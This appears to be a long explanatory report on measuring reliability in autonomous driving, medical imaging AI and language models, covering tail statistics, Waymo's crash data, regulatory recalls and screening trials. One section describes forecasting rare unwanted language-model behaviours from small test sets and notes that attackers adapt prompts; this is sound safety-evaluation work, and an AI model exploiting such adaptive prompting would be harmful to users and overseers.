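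Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, fitted a tail to driving behavior itself. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. They then measured how far the real acceleration differed from the prediction, in units of that standard deviation. The share of differences larger than s followed

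δ(s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

where a sets the scale and k, which is negative, sets how slowly the tail falls. The formula fitted data on human and automated driving from the United States, Europe and China well. A normal distribution underestimated the share of differences beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 70,000 on average.

Much of that gap probably arises because the network predicts too small a standard deviation. With a = 5 and k = −0.21, about the average value, the fitted curve has a standard deviation 2.2 times the predicted one. A normal distribution that wide would put 2.3 percent of differences beyond five, close to the fitted curve's 3.7 percent. The tail's shape matters much more at larger differences. The fitted curve puts about 1 difference in 2,000 beyond 20, while the wide normal distribution puts practically none there.

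Small errors in k also matter more further out. With a = 5, changing k from −0.20 to −0.25 doubles the share beyond 5, triples the share beyond 10 and multiplies the share beyond 50 by eleven, which is a full nine of reliability. The fits differ by more than that between datasets. On the fitted curves, Waymo's data has 3.6 times as many differences beyond 5 as Argoverse 2, another automated-driving dataset, but only 1/38 as many beyond 50. Ranking the two datasets by moderate differences would therefore give the wrong order for extreme ones.

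Chen and colleagues also ran traffic simulations with both distributions. With the normal distribution, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although real drivers would have had about 70. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which did not differ significantly from the real rate of about 2. But the test statistic reported for that comparison implies only about four simulated crashes. With so few crashes, the simulation's true rate could be anywhere from just under 1 to about 8 per million miles. The power law is clearly more realistic than the normal distribution, but the simulations are only weak evidence that it gets the crash rate right.

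### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts before the public sends it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to predict from the smaller test how the model will behave at the larger scale. For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model produces an unwanted behavior. This probability is informative even when the behavior never appears in testing, because a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it is more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

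They then converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). In the tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the worst prompt's score in a much larger set.

In tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten, or one nine, of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

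The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million from the same ten points. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but checking it would cost too much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen prompts. Its test involved a much smaller extrapolation, from 30 percent of a set of 7,725 prompts to the other 70 percent.

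Both approaches assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. This is reasonable for ordinary users but much less so for attackers, who change their prompts when they discover what works.

### Checking a list of skills

Scenario tests check whether a system can handle each situation on a list, much as a driving examiner checks a learner's turns and stops. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines such a test, set out at the University of Michigan, with an importance-sampled estimate of the crash rate. It cites a finding that over 90 percent of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. This doesn't show that ordinary conditions are riskier, since most driving happens in them, but it is a good reason to test basic skills as well as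 edge cases.

When another car cuts in, for example, the gap and the difference in speed between the two cars define each test case. The testers grade cases by how hard the automated car has to brake, skip the trivial and impossible ones, and choose more of those that need the hardest braking. They assume a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones, and use this assumption to calculate their confidence that the car can handle cut-ins in general.

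The cut-in example sets the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the resulting 95 percent confidence mostly reflects how much of the range the cases cover. Without that assumption, a car that passed 36 randomly chosen cases could still fail about 8 percent of the time, by the rule of three.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the university's test town. They ran every case three times and failed the system on a skill if it had even one collision. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills, including following another car, responding to a traffic light and stopping for a person at a crosswalk. It failed the other eight:

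| Situation | Test cases | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle straying into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% |

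The testers chose many hard cases, so these shares are not crash rates on the road. To estimate the crash rate, they ran about 3,500 laps of the town in importance-sampled traffic. Autoware had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 per million miles. That is 2.5 nines per mile for Autoware and 5.5 for the human drivers.

The true gap may be even larger, because Liu and colleagues bypassed the car's perception and gave the software the exact position of every object. Their estimate therefore leaves out crashes caused by failing to see something. However, Autoware is mainly a research platform, and they note that it may not match commercial systems, so the result is weak evidence about robotaxis. It is also an easy case for importance sampling, because the crash rate is so high that about 33,000 miles of plain simulation would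 have given an estimate to within 10 percent.

Simulated human drivers in the same town crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real rate. They crashed because they sometimes overlooked a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often they did so until the crashes matched real records. The close match is therefore not independent evidence that the simulation is realistic.

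Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software on the real track, using a dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all ten cases, which is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent.

### What the simulation leaves out

The laps also exposed a fault nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a very specific position, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The researchers reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. Because the fault appeared only at that position, it casts doubt on the assumption that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones.

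A simulation can therefore reveal failures its makers never thought of, but only if those failures arise from things they included. This one included other vehicles and a roundabout. It could not have revealed that fog blinds the car's cameras, because it did not test the software's ability to perceive its surroundings. The study by Feng and colleagues lists six layers of a driving situation, including weather, road signs and temporary changes such as roadworks, but mainly covers two, the shape of the road and moving vehicles. Scenario lists have the same limit, and near-miss records contain only the kinds of danger that produce near misses. All these methods estimate known dangers much better than unknown ones.

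This matters more as a system improves, because developers fix the failures they can simulate. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles in situations the simulator contains and once per million miles in situations it lacks. If developers cut the first rate a hundredfold, the simulated crash rate improves by two nines, but the real rate falls only from 2 to 1.01 crashes per million miles, an improvement of 0.3 nines.

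Developers reply that they can add missing situations as their vehicles record them on the road, and Feng and colleagues suggest extending their method to weather and other conditions in this way. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, propose building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, then updating the forecasts as new prompts arrive. DNV accepts that any guarantee depends on the simulator and the assumed mix of situations, but argues that such evidence is still valuable, especially when the assumptions are explicit enough for people to examine, challenge and update.

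Feedback from the road narrows the gap most for situations that are rare for one driver but common across a fleet. A company with 100 million miles of recordings has almost certainly captured a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles, and can simulate thousands of variations on it. But it has only about a 10 percent chance of having recorded any particular situation that occurs once every billion miles.

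## What driverless miles have and have not shown

Simulations leave out whatever their makers did not think to include, so developers also need evidence from public roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the longest record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car.

### Waymo's record by severity

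Waymo sets its crash rates beside a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on similar streets in the same cities. Both sides count every crash a car is involved in, whoever caused it. The comparison leaves out freeways. These are the latest figures, through June 2026, with counts worked back from Waymo's percentages:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's lead in nines |
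|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 0.7 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 0.7 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 1.3 |

The first two rows are based on many crashes, but the last is based on only three. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is therefore about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 expected, that is a reduction of 85 to 99 percent, or a lead of 0.8 to 2.0 nines. Waymo's cars clearly have far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but the reduction could be anywhere from sevenfold to ninetyfold.

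The count of three serious crashes could also grow, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has the police report and lists it as unknown until then. Another three serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 percent.

The published reduction in serious crashes has risen from 92 percent at 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026) to 94 percent at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and now 95 percent. Each percentage implies about three serious crashes in total. The figure rose because the fleet drove another 100 million miles without adding to that count. At its earlier crash rate, the fleet had about a one in six chance of doing that by luck, so the rise is no real evidence that the cars have improved.

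Common outcomes became measurable long before rare ones. The table below shows how many crashes human drivers would have had, at current benchmark rates, over each distance covered by Waymo's studies and releases. The last column uses a fatal-crash rate from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's study, described below.

| Rider-only miles | Any injury | Airbag | Serious or fatal | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
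| 7.1 million | 27 | 11 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 56.7 million | 214 | 91 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 127 million | 479 | 205 | 27 | 2.8 |
| 170.7 million | 644 | 275 | 36 | 3.8 |
| 271.3 million | 1,024 | 437 | 58 | 6.0 |

By the rule of three, even a perfect record proves little until human drivers would have had at least three crashes over the same distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes the Waymo researchers' finding of 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. That was too few miles to show anything about serious injuries, since human drivers would have had only one or two such crashes. By 56.7 million miles, the researchers could show a reduction in serious injuries, which eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives as 85 percent. The release at 127 million miles, covered in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*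 (2025), again claimed fewer serious injuries, over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 27 such crashes. Waymo is only now approaching the mileage needed to show whether its cars reduce deaths.

### Why the record on deaths is still weak

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, counted 4,895 cases of a human driver being involved in a fatal crash over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would give only three, partly because it counts deaths, while the IIHS figure counts a fatal collision between two cars twice.

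Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in any driverless operator's reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately for the miles since then, but it includes them in the serious category, so at most about three of its counted crashes were fatal. A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have a 1 in 400 chance of having none and about a 15 percent chance of having three or fewer, so the evidence of an improvement would be strong if Waymo had none and poor if it had three. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths.

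With such small numbers, a single reckless driver can change the result. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* describes a crash that happened too recently to be included in the June figures. By Waymo's account, a truck going over 80 miles an hour on a 35-mile-an-hour road hit a Waymo waiting at a traffic light and pushed it into a second Waymo. One person suffered life-threatening injuries. Waymo's method counts each Waymo in a crash separately, so if the police report lists those injuries as serious, this one crash would raise the count from three to five. The confidence interval assumes that the counted involvements are independent, but these two came from the same crash.

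Accumulating miles is no longer the obstacle it once seemed. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, and in early July 2026 it passed 275 million miles, the distance in RAND's no-deaths test. But it drove nearly all of those miles after its commercial launch, too late to inform the decision to launch. Waymo also pools miles from many versions of its software, because splitting them by version would leave too few for each.

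Because driverless cars have been involved in so few deaths, Waymo researchers turned to simulation. They reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the crashes people cause, but it can't reveal fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

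### An outside count

Waymo's employees chose the methods behind its figures, so the study by Teoh and colleagues is a useful check. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove almost exactly 50 million driverless miles. The main difficulty was that driverless operators had to report every bump to the federal government, while people often don't report even real crashes. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo says that 41 percent of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

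Teoh and colleagues read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They included doubtful cases, which raises the driverless cars' crash rate. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they judged 159 reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

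The result depends heavily on that filter. Before filtering, the sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or about 7.4 per million miles, which would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers. Deciding which crashes to keep is subjective, but when Jang had a language model apply a similar rule, it kept 27 percent of them, compared with 22 percent for Teoh and colleagues. That difference is too small to reverse the result.

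The figures by city are much less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent below in Los Angeles and 35 percent below in San Francisco, but 3 percent above in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.25.

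### Which crashes are left

Waymo has almost eliminated some types of crash, while others have fallen by only about half. These are its injury crashes through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
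| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The Waymo is probably the car in front in most of its rear-end crashes. Among the two-car rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the other car hit the Waymo in 13 and the Waymo hit the other car in two.

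Jang compared types of crash across all operators, without needing their mileage. Driverless cars' crashes were less than half as likely as human drivers' crashes to involve a turn across another vehicle's path, and about a fifth to a half as likely to involve no other vehicle. In rear-end crashes severe enough to compare, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

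Jang used a language model to sort the crashes based on the operators' written descriptions. The model recognized only 7 of 26 crashes in which the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, so Jang used the reports' coded fields for the rear-end ratio. The finding about turns still depends on the model's sorting. Comparing the shares of crash types can show that driverless cars have different kinds of crashes, but not whether they crash less often.

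The rear-end crashes limit how many more nines Waymo can gain by this measure. If it eliminated every other type of injury crash but still had the 88 rear-end ones, its rate would only halve, a gain of 0.3 of a nine. To gain a full nine, it would also need far fewer rear-end crashes, which would require people to drive into the back of its cars much less often or its cars to get much better at avoiding them.

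### Disputes over the human benchmark

Anyone can check much of Waymo's work. The crash reports are public, the company publishes the data behind its benchmark, and journals have reviewed the method. But the mileage figures come only from Waymo, and Teoh and colleagues had to use them too.

One dispute is about the injury crashes that human drivers don't report, which are 32 percent of the total according to a federal estimate. Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to include them. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to it would fall from 82 to 74 percent. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, so any underreporting by human drivers would make Waymo's reductions in those crashes look too small.

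Location makes a bigger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo gives more weight to the dense neighborhoods where its cars spend most of their time, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's choice matches its cars' driving more closely, but it also raises the human crash rate. Across Waymo's five areas, its cars' injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86, while the benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. The gap between the 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and the 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles therefore reflects differences in the benchmarks more than differences in how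 well the cars drive.

Even on the least favorable figures from both studies, Waymo has 55 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, though its lead shrinks to a third of a nine. Waymo's full count of alleged injuries gives 0.67 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' overall human rate, uncorrected for unreported crashes, is 1.49.

Neither study fully matches Waymo's cars and human drivers by road speed. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Faster roads cause more deaths, so human drivers who drove only on Waymo's streets might have had fewer than six fatal involvements.

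Waymo's cars also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Driverless crashes are less likely than human crashes to injure someone, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of that gap. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent, so empty cars can't explain most of its safety advantage over human drivers.

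The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the average driver a fair baseline, but they point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers directly, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 64 percent instead of 82.

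*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, with newer human-driven cars, from a study of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Those were 88 and 92 percent fewer than for all human-driven cars, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than for recent models. Better cars therefore explain very little of the difference, though the injury figure rests on only two claims, and Waymo helped with this study too.

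Insurers also have to decide how far such a record applies elsewhere. In the same paper, Jang estimates crash rates by combining each city's record with the average of all cities. A city's own record gets only 12 to 46 percent of the weight, even with 116 million miles in total. A new city has no record, and each software release changes the driving system.

### Failures that crash rates miss

Regulators have intervened several times over behavior that caused few crashes or none. In October 2025 NHTSA began looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

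dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating the software in all 2,895 affected cars by November 17, 2025, and filed a formal recall in December. NHTSA says most of the known incidents happened after that update, and in November 2026 it opened a review of whether the repair had worked. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

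A fleet of thousands of cars meets stopped school buses every school day, and the rule is simple. Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped at first, so they had detected something, but they then wrongly determined that they could go. A person at Waymo contributed to the mistake in January 2026, when a remote assistant wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The first repair was not enough, even though the fault was known and common.

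Freeway work zones followed a similar course. HeadTopics reports that in April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix ignored a sign closing a ramp, and that over five weeks the company's cars entered closed work zones at least 13 times. Waymo was driving about 20 million miles every five weeks, so this happened roughly 0.65 times per million miles, about as often as its cars have injury crashes. Only some of those miles were on freeways, so the rate per freeway mile was much higher.

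Waymo stopped freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software had failed to recognize ramp closures and work zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says the cars returned to freeways in July.

On November 5, three Waymos drove into a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the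 work-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

Those incidents therefore did not add to Waymo's crash counts, although each car could have killed a road worker. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways anyway, because the company has driven too few miles on them, so no one could have foreseen the danger from its good record on ordinary streets.

The three cars near Burlingame also show how shared software can make cars fail together. If each car had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a closed zone, the chance of all three entering would be one in a billion. But cars with the same software facing the same cones will probably make the same mistake. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several units fail at once.

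Floodwater is a rarer danger, at least for a fleet trained mostly in Arizona and California. In late April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to HeadTopics. Better sensors alone would not have prevented this, because the car had detected the danger but responded wrongly. Waymo paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia in May. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports a recall of more than 3,000 cars over the fault. While working on a repair, Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas. This makes the cars safer immediately, but it does so by shrinking their operating domain, the set of places and conditions in which they may drive.

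In December 2025 a fire cut the power to much of San Francisco, and Waymos stalled at the dark traffic lights. HeadTopics reports that they blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down the service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

One car that stops cautiously at a dark traffic light does little harm, but 63 cars doing so during an emergency can trap a fire engine. A citywide power cut affects every car in the city at once. In a log of miles, it looks like an ordinary rare event because a driver might see one only once in several years. If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, crash statistics would not include the death.

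### What other operators publish

No comparable record exists for Waymo's competitors. Teoh and colleagues write that other companies release little or no mileage data for their driverless cars, and that no national rule requires them to. The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim their technology is safer than human drivers, and that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

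Companies have to report crashes, so the numerator is public even when the denominator is not. These are the reports from July 2021 to December 2024, including tests with a human supervisor:

| Operator | Crashes in the sample | Possibly serious enough to report to police |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 |
| Others | 54 | 10 |

Waymo has the most crashes, probably because it drove the most miles. Cruise, which ended driverless driving in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had fewer crashes, but a larger share were serious enough to report. That could mean its cars drove worse or that they had fewer trivial bumps. Without Cruise's mileage, we can't tell from the table whether it was more dangerous than Waymo or than human drivers.

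Jang's method doesn't need mileage, but it has little data beyond Waymo. Without Waymo, the ratio of hitting to being hit in rear-end crashes is 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. This ratio suggests that the other operators' cars also rarely run into the vehicle in front, but it pools several companies and doesn't cover Tesla's driverless taxis, which started after the study period.

Teoh and colleagues found some text blacked out in nearly all the crash report descriptions they read, and a few were blacked out entirely. They recommend that NHTSA forbid complete redaction and require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless miles separate from supervised ones.

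## What reliability means in medical AI

A car crash is obvious when it happens, but a missed cancer can go unnoticed until the patient falls ill, perhaps years later. Doctors can also fail in two ways, by missing a disease or by raising a false alarm. A single success rate combines these errors, which can be badly misleading when the disease is rare.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 10,000 women get a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and 60 of them have cancer. A program that never flags anyone misses all 60 cancers but is right about the other 9,940 women, so it is 99.4 percent accurate, or 2.2 nines.

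Doctors therefore use separate figures for the sick and the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. A good breast screening program has a sensitivity of about 80 percent and a specificity of 98.5 percent, which would give these results:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 149 |
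| Cleared | 12 | 9,791 |

This program is 98.4 percent accurate, a full percentage point worse than the one that does nothing.

A woman who gets a result wants to know its predictive value, the probability that it is correct. Of the 197 women flagged, 48 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is 24 percent. Of the 9,803 women cleared, 9,791 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 99.9 percent. Both values depend on how common the disease is. If 600 of the 10,000 women had cancer, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 77 percent. A poor test can still have a high negative predictive value, as the program that never flags anyone does at 99.4 percent. For someone who has cancer, the relevant measure is sensitivity, which is 80 percent here, or 0.7 of a nine.

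Showing that a test misses at most 1 percent of cancers takes about 300 confirmed cancers with none missed, by the rule of three. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that means 50,000 screens, or about 79,000 if the test misses one cancer. Adding another nine, for a miss rate of at most 0.1 percent, takes 3,000 cancers with none missed and 500,000 screens. The testers also have to wait, often for two years, to learn which of the women they cleared had cancer.

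All breast screening programs miss far more than 1 percent of cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 70 to 72 percent in Germany, where two doctors read every scan, which puts the human benchmark at about half a nine.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in screening comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist then read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, two read those with a score of 10, and the program marked suspicious areas for them.

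The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

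| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers with AI. The measured rate was 12 percent lower with AI, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, just within that limit. The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Even with 106,000 women, there were only about 175 interval cancers, roughly 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group.

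The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is only 0.13 of a nine. The AI group had about 74 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so the AI helped find them earlier. Some might never have harmed anyone, and treating those does more harm than good. The position paper notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. A real benefit seems likely, though results from the next screening round would be better evidence.

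The clearest gain was in radiologists' workload. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that they had 44 percent less reading to do. But a radiologist still looked at every scan, so the MASAI trial did not test what would happen if the program cleared women by itself.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives some idea. Its researchers ran a similar program on 13,896 old scans, a sample that they had deliberately filled with cancers. Radiologists had found 949 of these cancers at screening, and another 305 were interval cancers. The published scores show how many of the 949 would have been lost if the program had cleared the lowest-scoring scans alone:

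| Scores cleared without a radiologist | Share of cancer-free scans cleared | Cancers lost, of 949 | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3 (0.3%) | 2.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 41% | 6 (0.6%) | 2.2 |
| 1 to 5 | 58% | 15 (1.6%) | 1.8 |
| 1 to 9 | 91% | 69 (7.3%) | 1.1 |

If screening detects five cancers per 1,000 women, clearing only the scans with a score of 1 would miss about 1.6 cancers per 100,000 women. In MASAI, double reading was followed by 176 interval cancers per 100,000. The estimate of 1.6 is based on only three cancers, so the true loss could easily be three times as high. Even then, it would be small compared with what radiologists miss today.

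### Chest X-rays with no human reader

Some doctors want to let a program report normal chest X-rays without a human. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for this in Britain, which has 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. Under its proposal, a clinician who doubted the program's report could still ask for a radiologist.

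In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, a program flagged 62 of 64 abnormal X-rays and cleared 346 of 458 normal ones. It could therefore have spared radiologists from reading two-thirds of the X-rays. But it missed two of the 64 abnormal ones, and with a sample that small, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

The same article cites a Danish study in which a similar program had a sensitivity of 99.1 percent, or two nines, but a specificity of only 28 percent. Only about 28 percent of the patients had normal X-rays, so the program could have cleared just 8 percent of all patients. A program can therefore reach two nines of sensitivity and save hardly any work. The two studies differ in their patients and software, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much is lost by raising sensitivity.

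The kinds of findings a program misses also matter. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* tested one program on emergency department patients. It caught all the fractures and every pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), 76 percent of opacities, 60 percent of pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) and only 33 percent of nodules (small spots that are usually harmless but can be early lung cancer). A department that judged the program by fractures alone would greatly overestimate its ability to detect nodules.

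The number of patients harmed depends on who gets the X-ray. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) puts the share of abnormal results in preventive chest X-rays at 1 to 20 percent. A program that misses 3 percent of abnormal X-rays would wrongly clear 3 people in 10,000 at the low end and 60 at the high end.

Human readers are again a weak benchmark. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024) cite reports that physicians miss findings in about 30 percent of abnormal chest X-rays. A missed finding may be an old rib fracture that needs no treatment. Some of these researchers work for Imagen Technologies, which develops AI for reading X-rays.

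### When a good average hides a dangerous failure

Researchers call it hidden stratification when a model does well on a disease overall but badly on a subtype nobody has labeled separately. Suppose 5 percent of cancers are of a rare, aggressive type. Model A catches 99 percent of the common cancers and 40 percent of the aggressive ones, so its overall sensitivity is 96.1 percent. Model B catches 96 percent of the common cancers and 90 percent of the aggressive ones, so its overall sensitivity is 95.7 percent. A hospital that compared only the overall figures would choose A, even though A misses 30 of every 50 aggressive cancers and B misses 5.

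In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) studied a large public collection of X-rays in which most pneumothorax patients had already received a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. A model trained on that collection ranked an X-ray with a treated pneumothorax above one without the condition 94 percent of the time. For an untreated pneumothorax, the figure was only 77 percent. The model had apparently learned to rely partly on the tube, which made it less reliable for the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

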